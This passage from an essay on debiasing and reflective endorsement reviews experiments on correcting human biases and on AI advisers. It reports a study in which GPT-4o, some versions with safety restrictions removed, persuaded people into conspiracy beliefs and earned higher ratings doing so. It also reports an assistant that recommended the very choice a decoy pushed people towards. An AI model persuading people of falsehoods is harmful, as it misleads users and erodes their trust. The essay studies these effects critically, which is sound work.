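The case for correction is strongest when an irrelevant option has influenced the choice. People abandon such choices after a few seconds' thought, and they change them more readily to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. If a user prefers an expensive phone contract only when the seller lists a worse one beside it, an assistant can reasonably expect her to be glad it pointed this out. But it can't be confident that she will change her choice, because few people in Bayle and colleagues' experiment did.

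The evidence on transitivity is more mixed. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants and most of the Cornell students corrected their violations. Most of the clear violations in Herweg and colleagues' study were intentional, but the researchers had chosen lotteries in which regret could lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An assistant that finds such a cycle in a user's preferences should therefore ask about it before assuming that the user wants a ranking.

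The evidence does not support treating the usual answers to the Allais paradox as mistakes. After hearing the arguments, about as many people adopt those answers as disown them. An assistant that corrected everyone towards the sure-thing principle would go against the considered view of a large minority, and it could not tell who they were without asking.

For dominance, the assistant should first make the options easier to compare. None of the 112 people who saw Herweg and colleagues' plain lists chose the worse lottery. They had read about the axiom beforehand, but so had the people who saw fuller displays and often broke it. A plainer display would not work for every choice, and it could hide something the user cares about, such as which prizes go together. But it takes the user very little time, which matters because people do not value the chance to reconsider very highly. When Nielsen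 and Rehbeck offered participants $1 to give up the chance to revise their choices, only 46% turned it down for at least one axiom.

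## Framing, probability and self-control

People who broke an axiom of risky choice were much more willing to correct themselves for some axioms than for others, and people's willingness to correct other well-known biases also varies. Errors about probability should be the easiest to correct, because the rules of probability don't depend on personal preference, but even then a sound explanation sometimes fails to persuade people.

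### Linda and the dice

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told students about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

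This is the conjunction fallacy. Whatever Linda is like,

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist),

so she cannot be likelier to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how closely each description resembled Linda, and the one that mentions feminism resembles her more.

The students may have taken "a bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, since people often mean that when they mention one alongside "a feminist bank teller". If so, they broke no rule of probability, and an AI that had asked them the question should correct its own wording, not their reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked 75 other students to rate the chance that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

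Tversky and Kahneman's evidence from practising physicians is stronger. The physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, and on average 91% of them rated a rare symptom combined with a common one as more probable than the rare symptom alone. When 62 of them were asked how they had read the list, all but two said they had taken each symptom to be one of several the patient might have. Their rankings therefore cannot be defended by saying that they took the rare symptom alone to mean the rare symptom without the common one.

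Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people would recognise the right reasoning by showing 58 students two arguments about Linda. The valid one was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but Linda might be a bank teller without being a feminist. The invalid one was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Sixty-five percent of the students found the invalid argument more convincing.

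The same rule did much better in a game of chance. Players choose a sequence of colors and win $25 if it turns up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence is red, green, red, red, red. Another adds a green in front, so it can never turn up without the shorter one. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, presumably because it has more green in it. But when 88 others read an argument for each sequence, 76% identified the argument for the shorter one as valid.

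Tversky and Kahneman attribute the dice argument's greater success to the betting, which draws attention to when one choice wins and the other loses. Betting also helped with Linda: when students could win $10 by betting on one of the two descriptions, the share who got it wrong fell to 56%. But the dice argument was also better written, with an explicit statement that you can win on the short sequence and lose on the long one but never the reverse. The students who read it were at Stanford, while those who read about Linda were at the University of British Columbia. Whatever the reason, an assistant whose first explanation fails should probably try presenting the problem as a bet before it concludes that the user has considered the rule and rejected it.

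Neither group of students was judging its own answers. Tversky and Kahneman came closest to that when they talked with 24 physicians, mostly hospital residents, about errors the physicians had just made on the symptom questions. The physicians did not defend their answers, though some mentioned "the nature of clinical experience", and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Most of the students without statistical training did not defend their answers either. One of them accepted the rule and said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." These are impressions, with no count of how many people accepted the rule, and few doctors would want to defend an elementary mistake in front of colleagues. Still, nobody seems to have rejected the rule itself, as Allais rejected the sure-thing principle.

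Tversky and Kahneman's definition of a fallacy requires this kind of acceptance. A judgment is a fallacy if most people who make it would agree, "after suitable explanation", that they had made a real error and not just a verbal one, that they would probably have repeated it, and that they should have known the answer or how to find it. This is in effect a test of reflective endorsement, although critics often accuse the two psychologists of holding people to textbook standards. "Suitable" has the same problem as Irving and Askell's "suitably". The Linda argument persuaded about a third of its readers and the dice argument three-quarters, so whether most people accept the correction depends on who writes the explanation.

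An AI faces a further difficulty because it usually hears only one judgment. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their average was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension, and their average was 0.47%. No forecaster contradicted herself, because each saw only one version. An assistant that suspects this error can ask how likely a break in relations would be for any reason.

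### Does understanding bring acceptance?

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments about Allais's gambles. They proposed that the better people understand a sound rule of reasoning, the more willing they should be to accept it. If this were true, reflective endorsement would be very informative, because whatever people came to accept on reflection would tend to be right.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West applied the principle in two ways, by comparing people of different ability and by explaining the standard reasoning to people who had not used it. The comparison mostly supported the standard answers. On seven reasoning tasks, including syllogisms and statistics problems, students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, gave more of these answers (the correlation with their combined score was 0.55).

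The principle failed on problems about background rates. In one of them, a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. In this city 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. If 100 accidents involved taxis in those proportions, the witness would say "blue" for 12 of the 15 blue taxis and for 17 of the 85 green ones. So the chance that the taxi was blue is

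12 / (12 + 17) = 41%.

Another problem concerned a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test for it detects every case, but 5% of healthy people also test positive. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the chance that they have the disease is just under 2%, because about 50 healthy people test positive for every person who has it.

On both problems, students who relied on the witness or the test result alone scored higher on measures of ability than those who gave roughly the textbook answer. Some of those who gave the textbook answer may have reached it by luck, since they used statistics less than the other students did on other problems. In a 1999 study, Stanovich and West explained the standard reasoning to people, but their answers did not move strongly towards the textbook answer on either problem.

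The textbook answer to the taxi problem is arguable, because the share of blue taxis in the city may differ from their share of the traffic that night, or of bad drivers. But the answer to the medical test problem is correct. A user who still believes that a positive result makes the disease 95% certain is wrong, however clever she is and however long she has thought about it, and the belief could lead her into treatment she doesn't need. She may reject the correct answer because it was explained poorly.

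Commentators on Stanovich and West's work raised similar doubts. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, found little evidence that anyone could successfully use the principle to choose between rival standards. *Normative and prescriptive implications of individual differences* (2001) says more bluntly that standards are justified "by analysis, not consensus". That seems right about the medical test, but it is less helpful with the Allais choices, where both sides had done the analysis. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, make the related point that the researchers who study these rules presumably understand them, yet often disagree about which are sound.

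### Two descriptions of one choice

A framing effect occurs when two equivalent descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. In the standard example, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the first programme. But when the programmes are described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die under the second, most people prefer the second.

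Kahneman and Tversky believed that people disown framing effects in their own choices. They wrote in 1984 that people who saw their conflicting answers were usually puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, these people still wanted to avoid risk when the outcomes were described as lives saved, to take risks when they were described as lives lost, and to be consistent. Kahneman later proposed that the decision maker should judge whether two versions of a problem differ enough to justify different choices, without "any judgment from on high". This would make framing an ideal case for the reflective endorsement test. But as McKenzie and colleagues point out, Kahneman and Tversky never reported how many people had wanted to be consistent.

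In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 psychology students nine pairs of problems, keeping the two versions of each pair apart. She then showed the students both versions of each pair together and asked whether one should treat the two situations the same way or differently. The table shows six of the pairs.

| Pair of situations | Students who answered the two differently | Students who said one should |
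|---|---|---|
| Disease programmes, as lives saved or lives lost | 65% | 10% |
| Petrol, with a discount for cash or a surcharge for credit | 23% | 0% |
| Driving to another shop to save $5 on a $125 jacket or a $15 calculator | 52% | 43% |
| Finishing a very rich cheesecake that you ordered or got free | 39% | 23% |
| Pricing a bottle of old wine as its seller or its buyer | 77% | 80% |
| Playing tennis with a painful elbow, with or without having paid $300 to join a club | 77% | 73% |

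The disease problem came out as Kahneman and Tversky expected. Even if every student who defended giving different answers had also given them, they would account for only 10 of the 65 percentage points. So at least 85% of the students whom the wording affected said it should not have mattered. The wine problem came out the other way, and the students' view is reasonable, since wanting more for something you own than you would pay for it is not obviously an error. With 31 students, each percentage could easily be off by 15 points or more. Some of the different answers were probably careless too, since nearly a quarter of the students answered the two versions of the petrol question differently even though it produced no overall framing effect.

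Later studies of the disease problem found less regret. McKenzie and colleagues report results from Frisch's 1993 repeat of the exercise for people whose answers had changed with the wording. In one experiment, 69% of them said that both versions deserved the same answer, but in another only 47% did. In McKenzie and colleagues' own version, about a fifth of participants switched between the safe programme and the gamble. They rated switching as somewhat reasonable, at 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3. The ratings hardly changed after everyone read an argument that only the outcomes matter and an argument that one can reasonably see the problem from more than one side. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, who were the most likely to have followed the arguments.

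### When the wording is evidence

One reason to defend a framing effect is that the wording can convey information. In another experiment, McKenzie and colleagues had people rate how lean or fatty some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market. When the label changed from "85% lean" to "15% fat", 45% gave a different rating. After seeing the two labels together, 15% of participants changed a rating, so at most a third of the people affected by the wording corrected themselves. After reading arguments for and against consistency, 2% changed a rating.

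The two labels describe the same beef, but people tend to mention fat when there is more of it than usual. A shopper who doesn't know how fatty beef usually is can sensibly treat "15% fat" as a hint that this beef is fattier than usual, and the question in this experiment asked for a comparison with other beef. An assistant that tells her the labels describe the same beef is right, but it hasn't told her whether 15% is a lot.

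An assistant could give the user the relevant average. McKenzie and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged a basketball player who had either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". The wording had much less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what a typical player scores. A medical example with survival and death rates swayed them as much as anyone else, so they were not resistant to wording in general. Missing background facts seem to explain a good part of such effects, and an assistant can supply facts more easily than lectures on consistency.

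McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown this explanation to work for the disease problem, where both programmes get the same kind of wording. They also wrote the arguments that their participants read, and they warn that the results may depend on the phrasing. *Are framing effects reasonable*, a summary of what looks like the same beef experiment, is less favourable to their view than the averages suggest. Only 34% of participants began by calling it reasonable to respond differently to the two labels. That share rose after they had read both arguments, but their ratings of the beef became more consistent. An assistant would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether it asked these people about the principle or watched them revise their ratings.

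McKenzie and colleagues defend people's choices in the disease problem by appealing to unsettled preferences. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure in mind. Someone may likewise want both to be sure of saving some people and to have a chance of saving everyone, without having decided which matters more. The wording can then tip her choice either way, and neither choice is worse by her own standards. Her situation is like that of the man with the cake and the fruit, but with more at stake. McKenzie and colleagues concede an exception. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, people made one choice about gains and another about losses, and many picked a pair that was worse overall than another available pair. Even people with unsettled preferences have a good reason to avoid that.

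Even a user who rejects the framing effect in her own choices has agreed only that both wordings should get the same answer, and she may not have decided what that answer is. As with Savage's table of tickets, an assistant can show her both descriptions side by side, but her agreement doesn't permit it to choose the programme for her.

The assistant also can't assume that thoughtful users are immune. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, found both framing effects and the Allais pattern in people who are good with numbers and inclined to check their first answers. A habit of reflection may not help much if a person sees only one of the two descriptions, because they have no second choice to compare with the first.

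Similar reasoning applies to the attraction effect, in which a useless third option changes the choice between the other two. Gaudeul and Crosetto's experiment suggests that people soon correct this by themselves, but the third option can also be informative. If a shop sells 5 gigabytes of data for $30 next to 10 gigabytes for $30, a customer who knows nothing about phone contracts learns that 10 for $30 is a good price in that shop. She doesn't learn how it compares with prices in other shops, but an assistant that has checked them can tell her.

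### Sunk costs

The tennis question in Frisch's table is about a sunk cost. Students imagined having tennis elbow that made playing extremely painful and that, according to a doctor, would hurt for about a year. They estimated that they would play about ten times in the next six months if they had paid $300 to join a club, and about six times otherwise. Most of them also said that the payment ought to make a difference (73% according to Frisch's table, 80% according to her text). On either figure, at most about a third of the students influenced by the $300 could have thought that it ought not to influence them.

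Frisch concluded that people reject the economists' principle of ignoring sunk costs. But her two versions differ in more than the sunk cost. A member who has paid $300 can presumably play for free, while the other version gives no price for a game. Someone who joins a club for six months also probably cares more about tennis. Either difference could have been a student's reason for saying that the situations deserved different treatment.

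The cheesecake question has fewer complications. After two bites you have already had too much sugar, and the rest of the cake tastes the same whether you ordered it or the restaurant gave it to you for free. 39% of the students answered differently in the two cases, but only 23% said one should, so at least two in five of those whose answers differed did not think they should. A handful of students is weak evidence, but the contrast fits Białek and Biesiada's finding that people who honour sunk costs in one story often ignore them in another.

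Frisch only compared the versions and did not give her students the argument for ignoring money already spent. There is little evidence about what people think after hearing that argument. Lectures on sunk costs had barely helped Arkes and Blumer's economics students, but the students might still have rejected their own choice of ski trip if someone had pointed out that the lectures applied to it.

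People may also have a decent reason to consider what they have already spent. A student who can't decide between two university courses, and switches whenever the other looks slightly better, pays fees for both and finishes neither. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that when preferences are unsettled, sticking to earlier choices can protect people from such expensive inconsistency. This argument suits the undecided student better than the tennis player, who has a clear reason to stop every time she serves.

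For now, an assistant that sees someone honouring a sunk cost should expect disagreement. It could ask the tennis player whether she would play this week if her club membership had been free. If she says no, the assistant has found something she may well want to correct. If she says yes, she likes tennis enough to play despite her elbow.

### Earlier and later wishes

Biases about probability and wording involve a person and a standard. Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, involves a person and herself at another time. Economists often model it by multiplying all future costs and benefits by the same number below 1. Suppose that number is 0.75, and a worker is considering putting some of her pay into a pension. Going without the money will cost her 10 units of satisfaction on payday, and the pension will bring her 12 units in old age. A year in advance,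 both lie in the future, so the plan is worth

0.75 × 12 − 0.75 × 10 = 1.5,

and she wants to save. On payday the cost has arrived, and the same plan is worth

0.75 × 12 − 10 = −1,

so she spends the money. She has learned nothing new in the meantime and has misunderstood nothing, which means that checking for misunderstandings, the most reliable of the methods that Bernheim and colleagues tested, would not flag her choice.

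To use reflective endorsement as a test, somebody must decide when to ask the person. Someone who endorses saving a year ahead may endorse spending on payday, even after careful thought. Ludwig and colleagues define the considered choice by what a person could know at the time, which suggests asking on payday. Yet their leading example of good help with decisions is Save More Tomorrow, in which workers commit in advance to saving.

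The usual argument for siding with the planner is that she is calm and has nothing immediate to gain, and that her older self will agree with her. Ludwig and colleagues cite a representative survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life. But a 70-year-old who says so is wishing for more money now in exchange for sacrifices she would have made at 35, and most people would probably wish for that. The survey would be better evidence of past mistakes if it had also included a question about what respondents would have given up to save more.

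People's willingness to bind themselves is more persuasive, because a person whose earlier and later wishes agree has little reason to give up a future option. The snack lover who buys only small bags of Doritos has conflicting wishes, and so, perhaps, do many of the workers in the first trial of Save More Tomorrow. Of the 315 employees the firm approached, 286 wanted to talk to the investment consultant, and 84% of those who met him agreed to save more. That is about three-quarters of everyone approached, a high acceptance rate for any correction.

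Some of it was due to the consultant. His software usually recommended the largest contribution the plan allowed, and he had noticed that the average worker who saw this figure "shuts down and does nothing". So he first asked what each worker was willing to save, and he advised an increase of at most five percentage points unless the worker volunteered for more. The workers were endorsing a correction he had already reduced to suit them. That seems a sensible way to give advice, but it makes the acceptance rate a poor measure of how many workers thought they had been saving too little.

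Most workers' preference for waiting until their next pay rise is ambiguous as well. A present-biased worker would like waiting because it puts the cost in the future. But the consultant also reported that most of the workers could barely make ends meet. An unbiased worker with no money to spare would also wait for the pay rise, because she would have some then.

Demand for commitment can also come from confusion. People may agree to a limit because it sounds virtuous, because they want to please whoever offers it, or because they haven't considered that it will sometimes stop them from doing something they need to do. The control rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck used for axioms suggest checking for this by offering people the opposite commitment too. If someone signs a contract to visit the gym more often, and would as readily sign one to visit it less often, her signature is little evidence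 of how often she wants to go.

An assistant will face this conflict directly when a user asks it on Sunday to block her shopping apps on weekday evenings, then asks it on Tuesday evening to unblock them. Keeping the block is not paternalism in Dworkin's sense if she consented on Sunday to being refused on Tuesday. But she might have a good reason to want the apps unblocked, such as a child who needs shoes for the morning. A partial solution is to let her change the limit at any time but delay the change until the next day, except in emergencies. Her request on Tuesday would then concern the future, as Sunday's did, and if she still wants the block removed, she has probably changed her mind.

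### The biases compared

The table lists these findings alongside one about choices involving risk. "Accepted" means different things in different rows because some researchers asked people about a principle and others let people change their answers.

| Bias | How researchers asked | Share who accepted the correction | Confidence in the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy, Linda | Choose between a valid and an invalid argument | 35% | Moderate; 58 students, and nobody revised an answer |
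| Conjunction fallacy, dice | Judge a valid and an invalid argument | 76% | Moderate; 88 students, and nobody revised an answer |
| Conjunction fallacy, symptoms | Discuss physicians' own errors with them | No count, but they did not defend their answers | Low; 24 physicians in a group |
| Neglect of background rates | Explain the standard reasoning | No strong movement towards it | Moderate; two problems, one of them open to dispute |
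| Framing, disease problem | Ask whether both versions deserve the same answer | At least 85% of those affected in 1989; 69% and 47% in 1993 | Low; the studies disagree |
| Framing, ground beef | Show both labels and allow changes | At most a third of those affected | Moderate; the wording may carry real information |
| Attraction effect and similar | Show the rule next to the choices that break it | 78% of violations in the laboratory; 21% online | Low on the share; better that the effect fades with time |
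| Sunk cost, tennis club | Ask whether the payment should matter | At most about a third of those affected | Low; 31 students, and the versions differ in other ways |
| Sunk cost, cheesecake | Ask whether the payment should matter | At least two in five of those affected | Low; 31 students |
| Saving too little | Offer advice and a later start | 84% of those who took advice | High for the take-up; low as a sign of earlier mistakes |

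## Debiasing and the biases people cannot see in themselves

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether people accept a correction. Research on debiasing (training, warnings or advice intended to reduce biases) usually measures whether the bias gets smaller, which is a different question. Arkes and Blumer's economics students presumably accepted what their lecturers taught them about sunk costs, but the teaching barely changed their choices.

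A correction can also be unwelcome even when it works. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) mentions some evidence that smokers overestimate the health risks of smoking. Giving them the right figures would remove a bias, but it might lead some to smoke more, and a smoker trying to quit might wish nobody had told her.

### Warnings, feedback and practice

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described four things a trainer can do about a bias: warn people that it exists, explain which way it pushes them, give them feedback on their own answers, and coach them at length. Warnings are the easiest to give but seem to help least. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) cites several studies in which teaching people about biases in the abstract did not reduce them. Having people ask themselves why their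 first judgment might be wrong, a technique called considering the opposite, has worked better. An assistant could prompt this with one question, for example by asking the airline president to suppose that the finished plane has sold badly and to explain why.

Practice with feedback can work very well, but often only for the task that people practised. Weather forecasters, who find out every day whether it rained, judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident when they answer general-knowledge questions.

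Morewedge and colleagues tried to teach something more general in a single session. In two experiments funded by a US intelligence research agency, 481 people in Pittsburgh either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video. Both covered three biases and how to avoid them. The game also prompted players to make biased decisions, showed each player how biased their decisions had been, and gave them practice problems. Participants took tests before the training, right after it, and two or three months later. The table shows how far their average bias scores fell, with the change in standard deviations in brackets. Psychologists usually call a change of 0.8 large.

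| Training | Biases covered | Straight after | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | Confirmation bias, bias blind spot, blaming people's character for what their situation made them do | 46% (1.68) | 35% (1.11) |
| First video | The same | 19% (0.69) | 20% (0.66) |
| Second game | Anchoring on the first number seen, assuming others think as one does, judging probability by resemblance | 32% (1.74) | 24% (1.16) |
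| Second video | The same | 26% (1.75) | 19% (1.07) |

These are large effects for an hour of training. But the experiments had no untrained control group, so part of the improvement may come from taking similar tests three times, or from knowing what the tests measure after just hearing about the biases. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other, although the game took twice as long.

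Morewedge and colleagues also tested how well people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. Immediately after training in the first experiment, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 and people who had played the game scored 59. Yet the video group showed more bias in their own answers. An assistant that teaches a user to name her error, and hears her agree that it is one, may have done little to stop her from repeating it.

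### Outside the laboratory

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested the first game on 290 graduate business students at HEC Paris who did not know that anyone was measuring their biases. In one of their ordinary courses, the students had to decide whether a motor-racing team should compete on a cold day, a case modelled on the decision to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger. One graph, of engine failures at different temperatures, looks inconclusive. Students who compare it with a second graph, of races without a failure, can see that the engine is almost certain to fail. Among students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had played it, on average 18 days earlier.

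Sellier and colleagues report in their abstract that trained students were 29% less likely to choose racing, but a fall from 72% to 59% is a reduction of about a fifth. The students also picked their own training sessions, and those who trained before the case scored slightly higher on a test of whether people check their first answers. The training may have raised their scores, or more careful students may have signed up early. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by comparing students who trained within three days before the case with those who trained within three days after it. The gap was larger in this comparison, at 73% against 48%, but it included only 94 students.

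All but two of the 318 students on the courses volunteered for the training, which the school said could improve their "managerial decision-making ability". They endorsed the training before they knew what it would correct. This is some evidence that people want help with their biases in general, but it doesn't show that a student who chose to race would later agree that she had been wrong.

One field experiment is limited evidence. Korteling and colleagues searched for studies of debiasing training that had followed people for at least two weeks or tested them on realistic decisions unlike those in the training. Only 12 papers qualified, 11 of them about games or videos, and one had examined transfer to a different setting. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

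Two programmes in Chicago, both described by Ludwig and colleagues, provide stronger evidence because researchers measured what people did on the street. In Becoming a Man, young men met with a facilitator for an hour a week to learn about biases and discuss examples from their own lives. Sara Heller and co-authors reported in 2017 that it reduced arrests for violent crime by 45–50% in two randomised trials. Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah later developed a related course for the police. Officers faced ambiguous situations in a simulator, had to work out what was happening and what to do, and were then shown errors in their decisions. In a randomised trial with 2,070 officers, published in 2025, the course reduced both non-lethal uses of force and discretionary arrests for minor offences by 23%. It also reduced racial disparities in those arrests.

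Ludwig and colleagues think practice explains these results and AI could supply far more of it at almost no extra cost per person. They may be right about the simulator. It is harder to say for Becoming a Man, because a weekly group with a facilitator offers a teenager much more than practice.

Arrest records can't show whether these people came to see their earlier behaviour as mistaken. A young man may walk away from a fight because he now thinks fighting over an insult is stupid. Or he may have learned to pause while still believing that backing down will lose him respect he needs. A police officer's opinion should carry less weight in any case, because the person subjected to force also has a stake in whether the officer learns to use less of it.

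### Advice from a language model

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a study by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy. BIT gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US a series of imaginary decisions and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group had no AI. The second could consult Pip, an assistant built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. The third had to send Pip at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to consult Pip, but for this group BIT had instructed Pip to ask open questions and let people reach their own conclusions.

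In the sunk-cost problem, a club organiser has booked a hotel room for a meeting and then hears that the library has a better one for free. Some participants read that the club had paid $300 it could not get back, and others read that it had paid $30 and still owed $270. In the outcome-bias problem, a taxi driver takes the route that makes 11% of drivers late, instead of one that makes 15% late, and gets stuck behind a truck. Many people then switch to the worse route for the next trip. The table shows how much the irrelevant detail changed people's answers in each group.

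| What changed the answers | No AI | AI on request | AI required | AI required, questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent (share keeping the hotel) | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| One bad journey (share taking the worse route) | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| A random number (median estimate of daily US births) | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
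| A useless third option (share choosing the cheapest) | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

Pip's advice clearly reduced the first three biases when people had to consult it. But the births question shows that a bias can disappear without anyone reasoning better. People said whether the number of babies born each day was above or below a figure they knew was random, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the number. The true number is about 9,900, and Pip's advice most likely just gave them a rough version of it. That helps somebody who wants to know how many babies are born, but it teaches them nothing about anchoring.

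On the last question, the advice made things worse. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online bundle for $125, and half of them also saw a print-only subscription for $125. Without AI, adding this useless option did not make the bundle more popular. BIT's own trials of Pip suggest what went wrong when people consulted it. Pip could identify the print-only offer as a decoy, warn that it pushes people towards the bundle, then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice. A user who read this would have good reason to believe that Pip had protected her from a trick, and might well have endorsed the advice if asked.

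The questions-only version seems closest to reflective endorsement, but it did not clearly reduce any of the biases in the table. In *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025) found something similar when 434 people made decisions before and after one exchange with ChatGPT. The exchange reduced the biases in every scenario they tried, but instructing ChatGPT to encourage reflection did not increase the effect. People filling in a short online survey probably did not think very hard about Pip's questions. They may instead have reflected and stood by their answers, but that is hard to believe in the case of the taxi driver, who wants to be on time and has reliable figures for both routes.

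Open questions did affect people's answers to a moral problem. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a man in front of it to save five. The questions-only Pip narrowed the gap between the two answers by about 14 percentage points. BIT suggests that Pip made people notice the similarities between the two cases. BIT also points out that pushing the man uses him as a means to an end, which is a respectable reason to treat the cases differently, so the people who became more consistent had not necessarily corrected an error.

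None of the improvement carried over when BIT removed the AI and gave everyone two new problems, one of them about a non-refundable cinema ticket for a film with terrible reviews. People who had used Pip were about as biased as people who had not. Ludwig and colleagues would probably expect this, since getting advice once doesn't give people practice. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, a 2024 paper, similarly distinguishes AI that improves the result of a task from AI that trains people to decide better without it. The paper aimed for the latter.

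BIT asked participants how satisfied they were with Pip but did not publish the answers, and it did not ask whether they thought they had been about to make a mistake. The drop-out rate is the closest available evidence of their opinion. Of the people without AI, 6% abandoned the survey, compared with 30% of those who had to consult Pip and 35% of those who had to answer its questions. Some surely left because they were tired of waiting for replies. BIT warns that, in the worst case, the drop-outs could account for some of the effects or even reverse them.

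An AI can also add a bias of its own. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people in which those who saw both a model's answers and its stated confidence became substantially more confident. Someone whose confidence rises this way may endorse a correction more firmly than the evidence justifies.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

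The best-known attempt to correct people with a language model targeted their beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Earlier attempts had mostly given everyone the same material, as Dollman (2025) notes in *Debunkbot Analysis*, but this AI could respond to each person's own reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect lasted at least two months, and people also became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories.

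The journal *Science* later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reported that the paper's analysis had applied its participant screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. The reduction was still about 20% and still lasted two months.

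Other studies support the finding. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extends it to beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which the effect did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. If people were merely deferring to a computer, they would presumably have changed their minds less when they thought they were talking to a human.

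*Just the facts*, a follow-up to the original study, tested what caused the effect. Among the variations tested, the effect disappeared only when the AI was told to persuade people without counterevidence. The overwhelming majority of people who felt persuaded credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. People more willing to consider opposing views also changed their minds more.

This is about as close as the debiasing literature comes to a correction that works and that people endorse. Participants saw evidence, changed their minds to some extent, and gave the evidence as their reason. The endorsement was only partial, since a 20% fall leaves most of the belief in place. It is also a little uncomfortable that, according to the Science Media Centre, the researchers had told the AI to "very effectively persuade" people, although a fact-check of a sample of its claims found 99% of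 them true.

An AI can get the same kind of agreement for a falsehood. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safety restrictions removed, the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did much the same. People rated the AI higher when it argued for the conspiracy, and their trust in AI also increased more. A developer who chose between the two by user preference would therefore have chosen the AI that promoted conspiracies.

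Encouragingly, a further conversation with an AI that corrected the claims reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. These results support including the relevant facts in the definition of reflective endorsement, so that agreement based on false evidence does not count, however sincere.

But the person who agrees may be unable to tell which kind of evidence she has seen. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people worked with several algorithms, one accurate and one biased. The biased algorithm increased their bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy, yet they said the accurate one had influenced them more. So if an assistant asks people whether its advice changed their minds for good reasons, they will probably say yes a little too often.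 The next section discusses how far an AI could exploit this.

### The bias blind spot

Someone can accept a rule, agree that people often break it, and still not believe that she is breaking it now. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described this as the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in other people more readily than in oneself. In 2015 Irene Scopelliti and colleagues published a 14-question scale to measure it, on which a score above zero means that a person considers herself less biased than others. In Sellier and colleagues' experiment, the untrained students averaged 1.27 and the trained students 0.88, though the training had given the second group some reason to think themselves less biased than most people.

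If everyone judged themselves and their peers correctly, the scores in a group would average about zero, because members can't, on average, be less biased than the group average. A positive average therefore shows that some people are wrong about themselves, but not which ones. So a user who says she is less prone to a bias than most people may be right.

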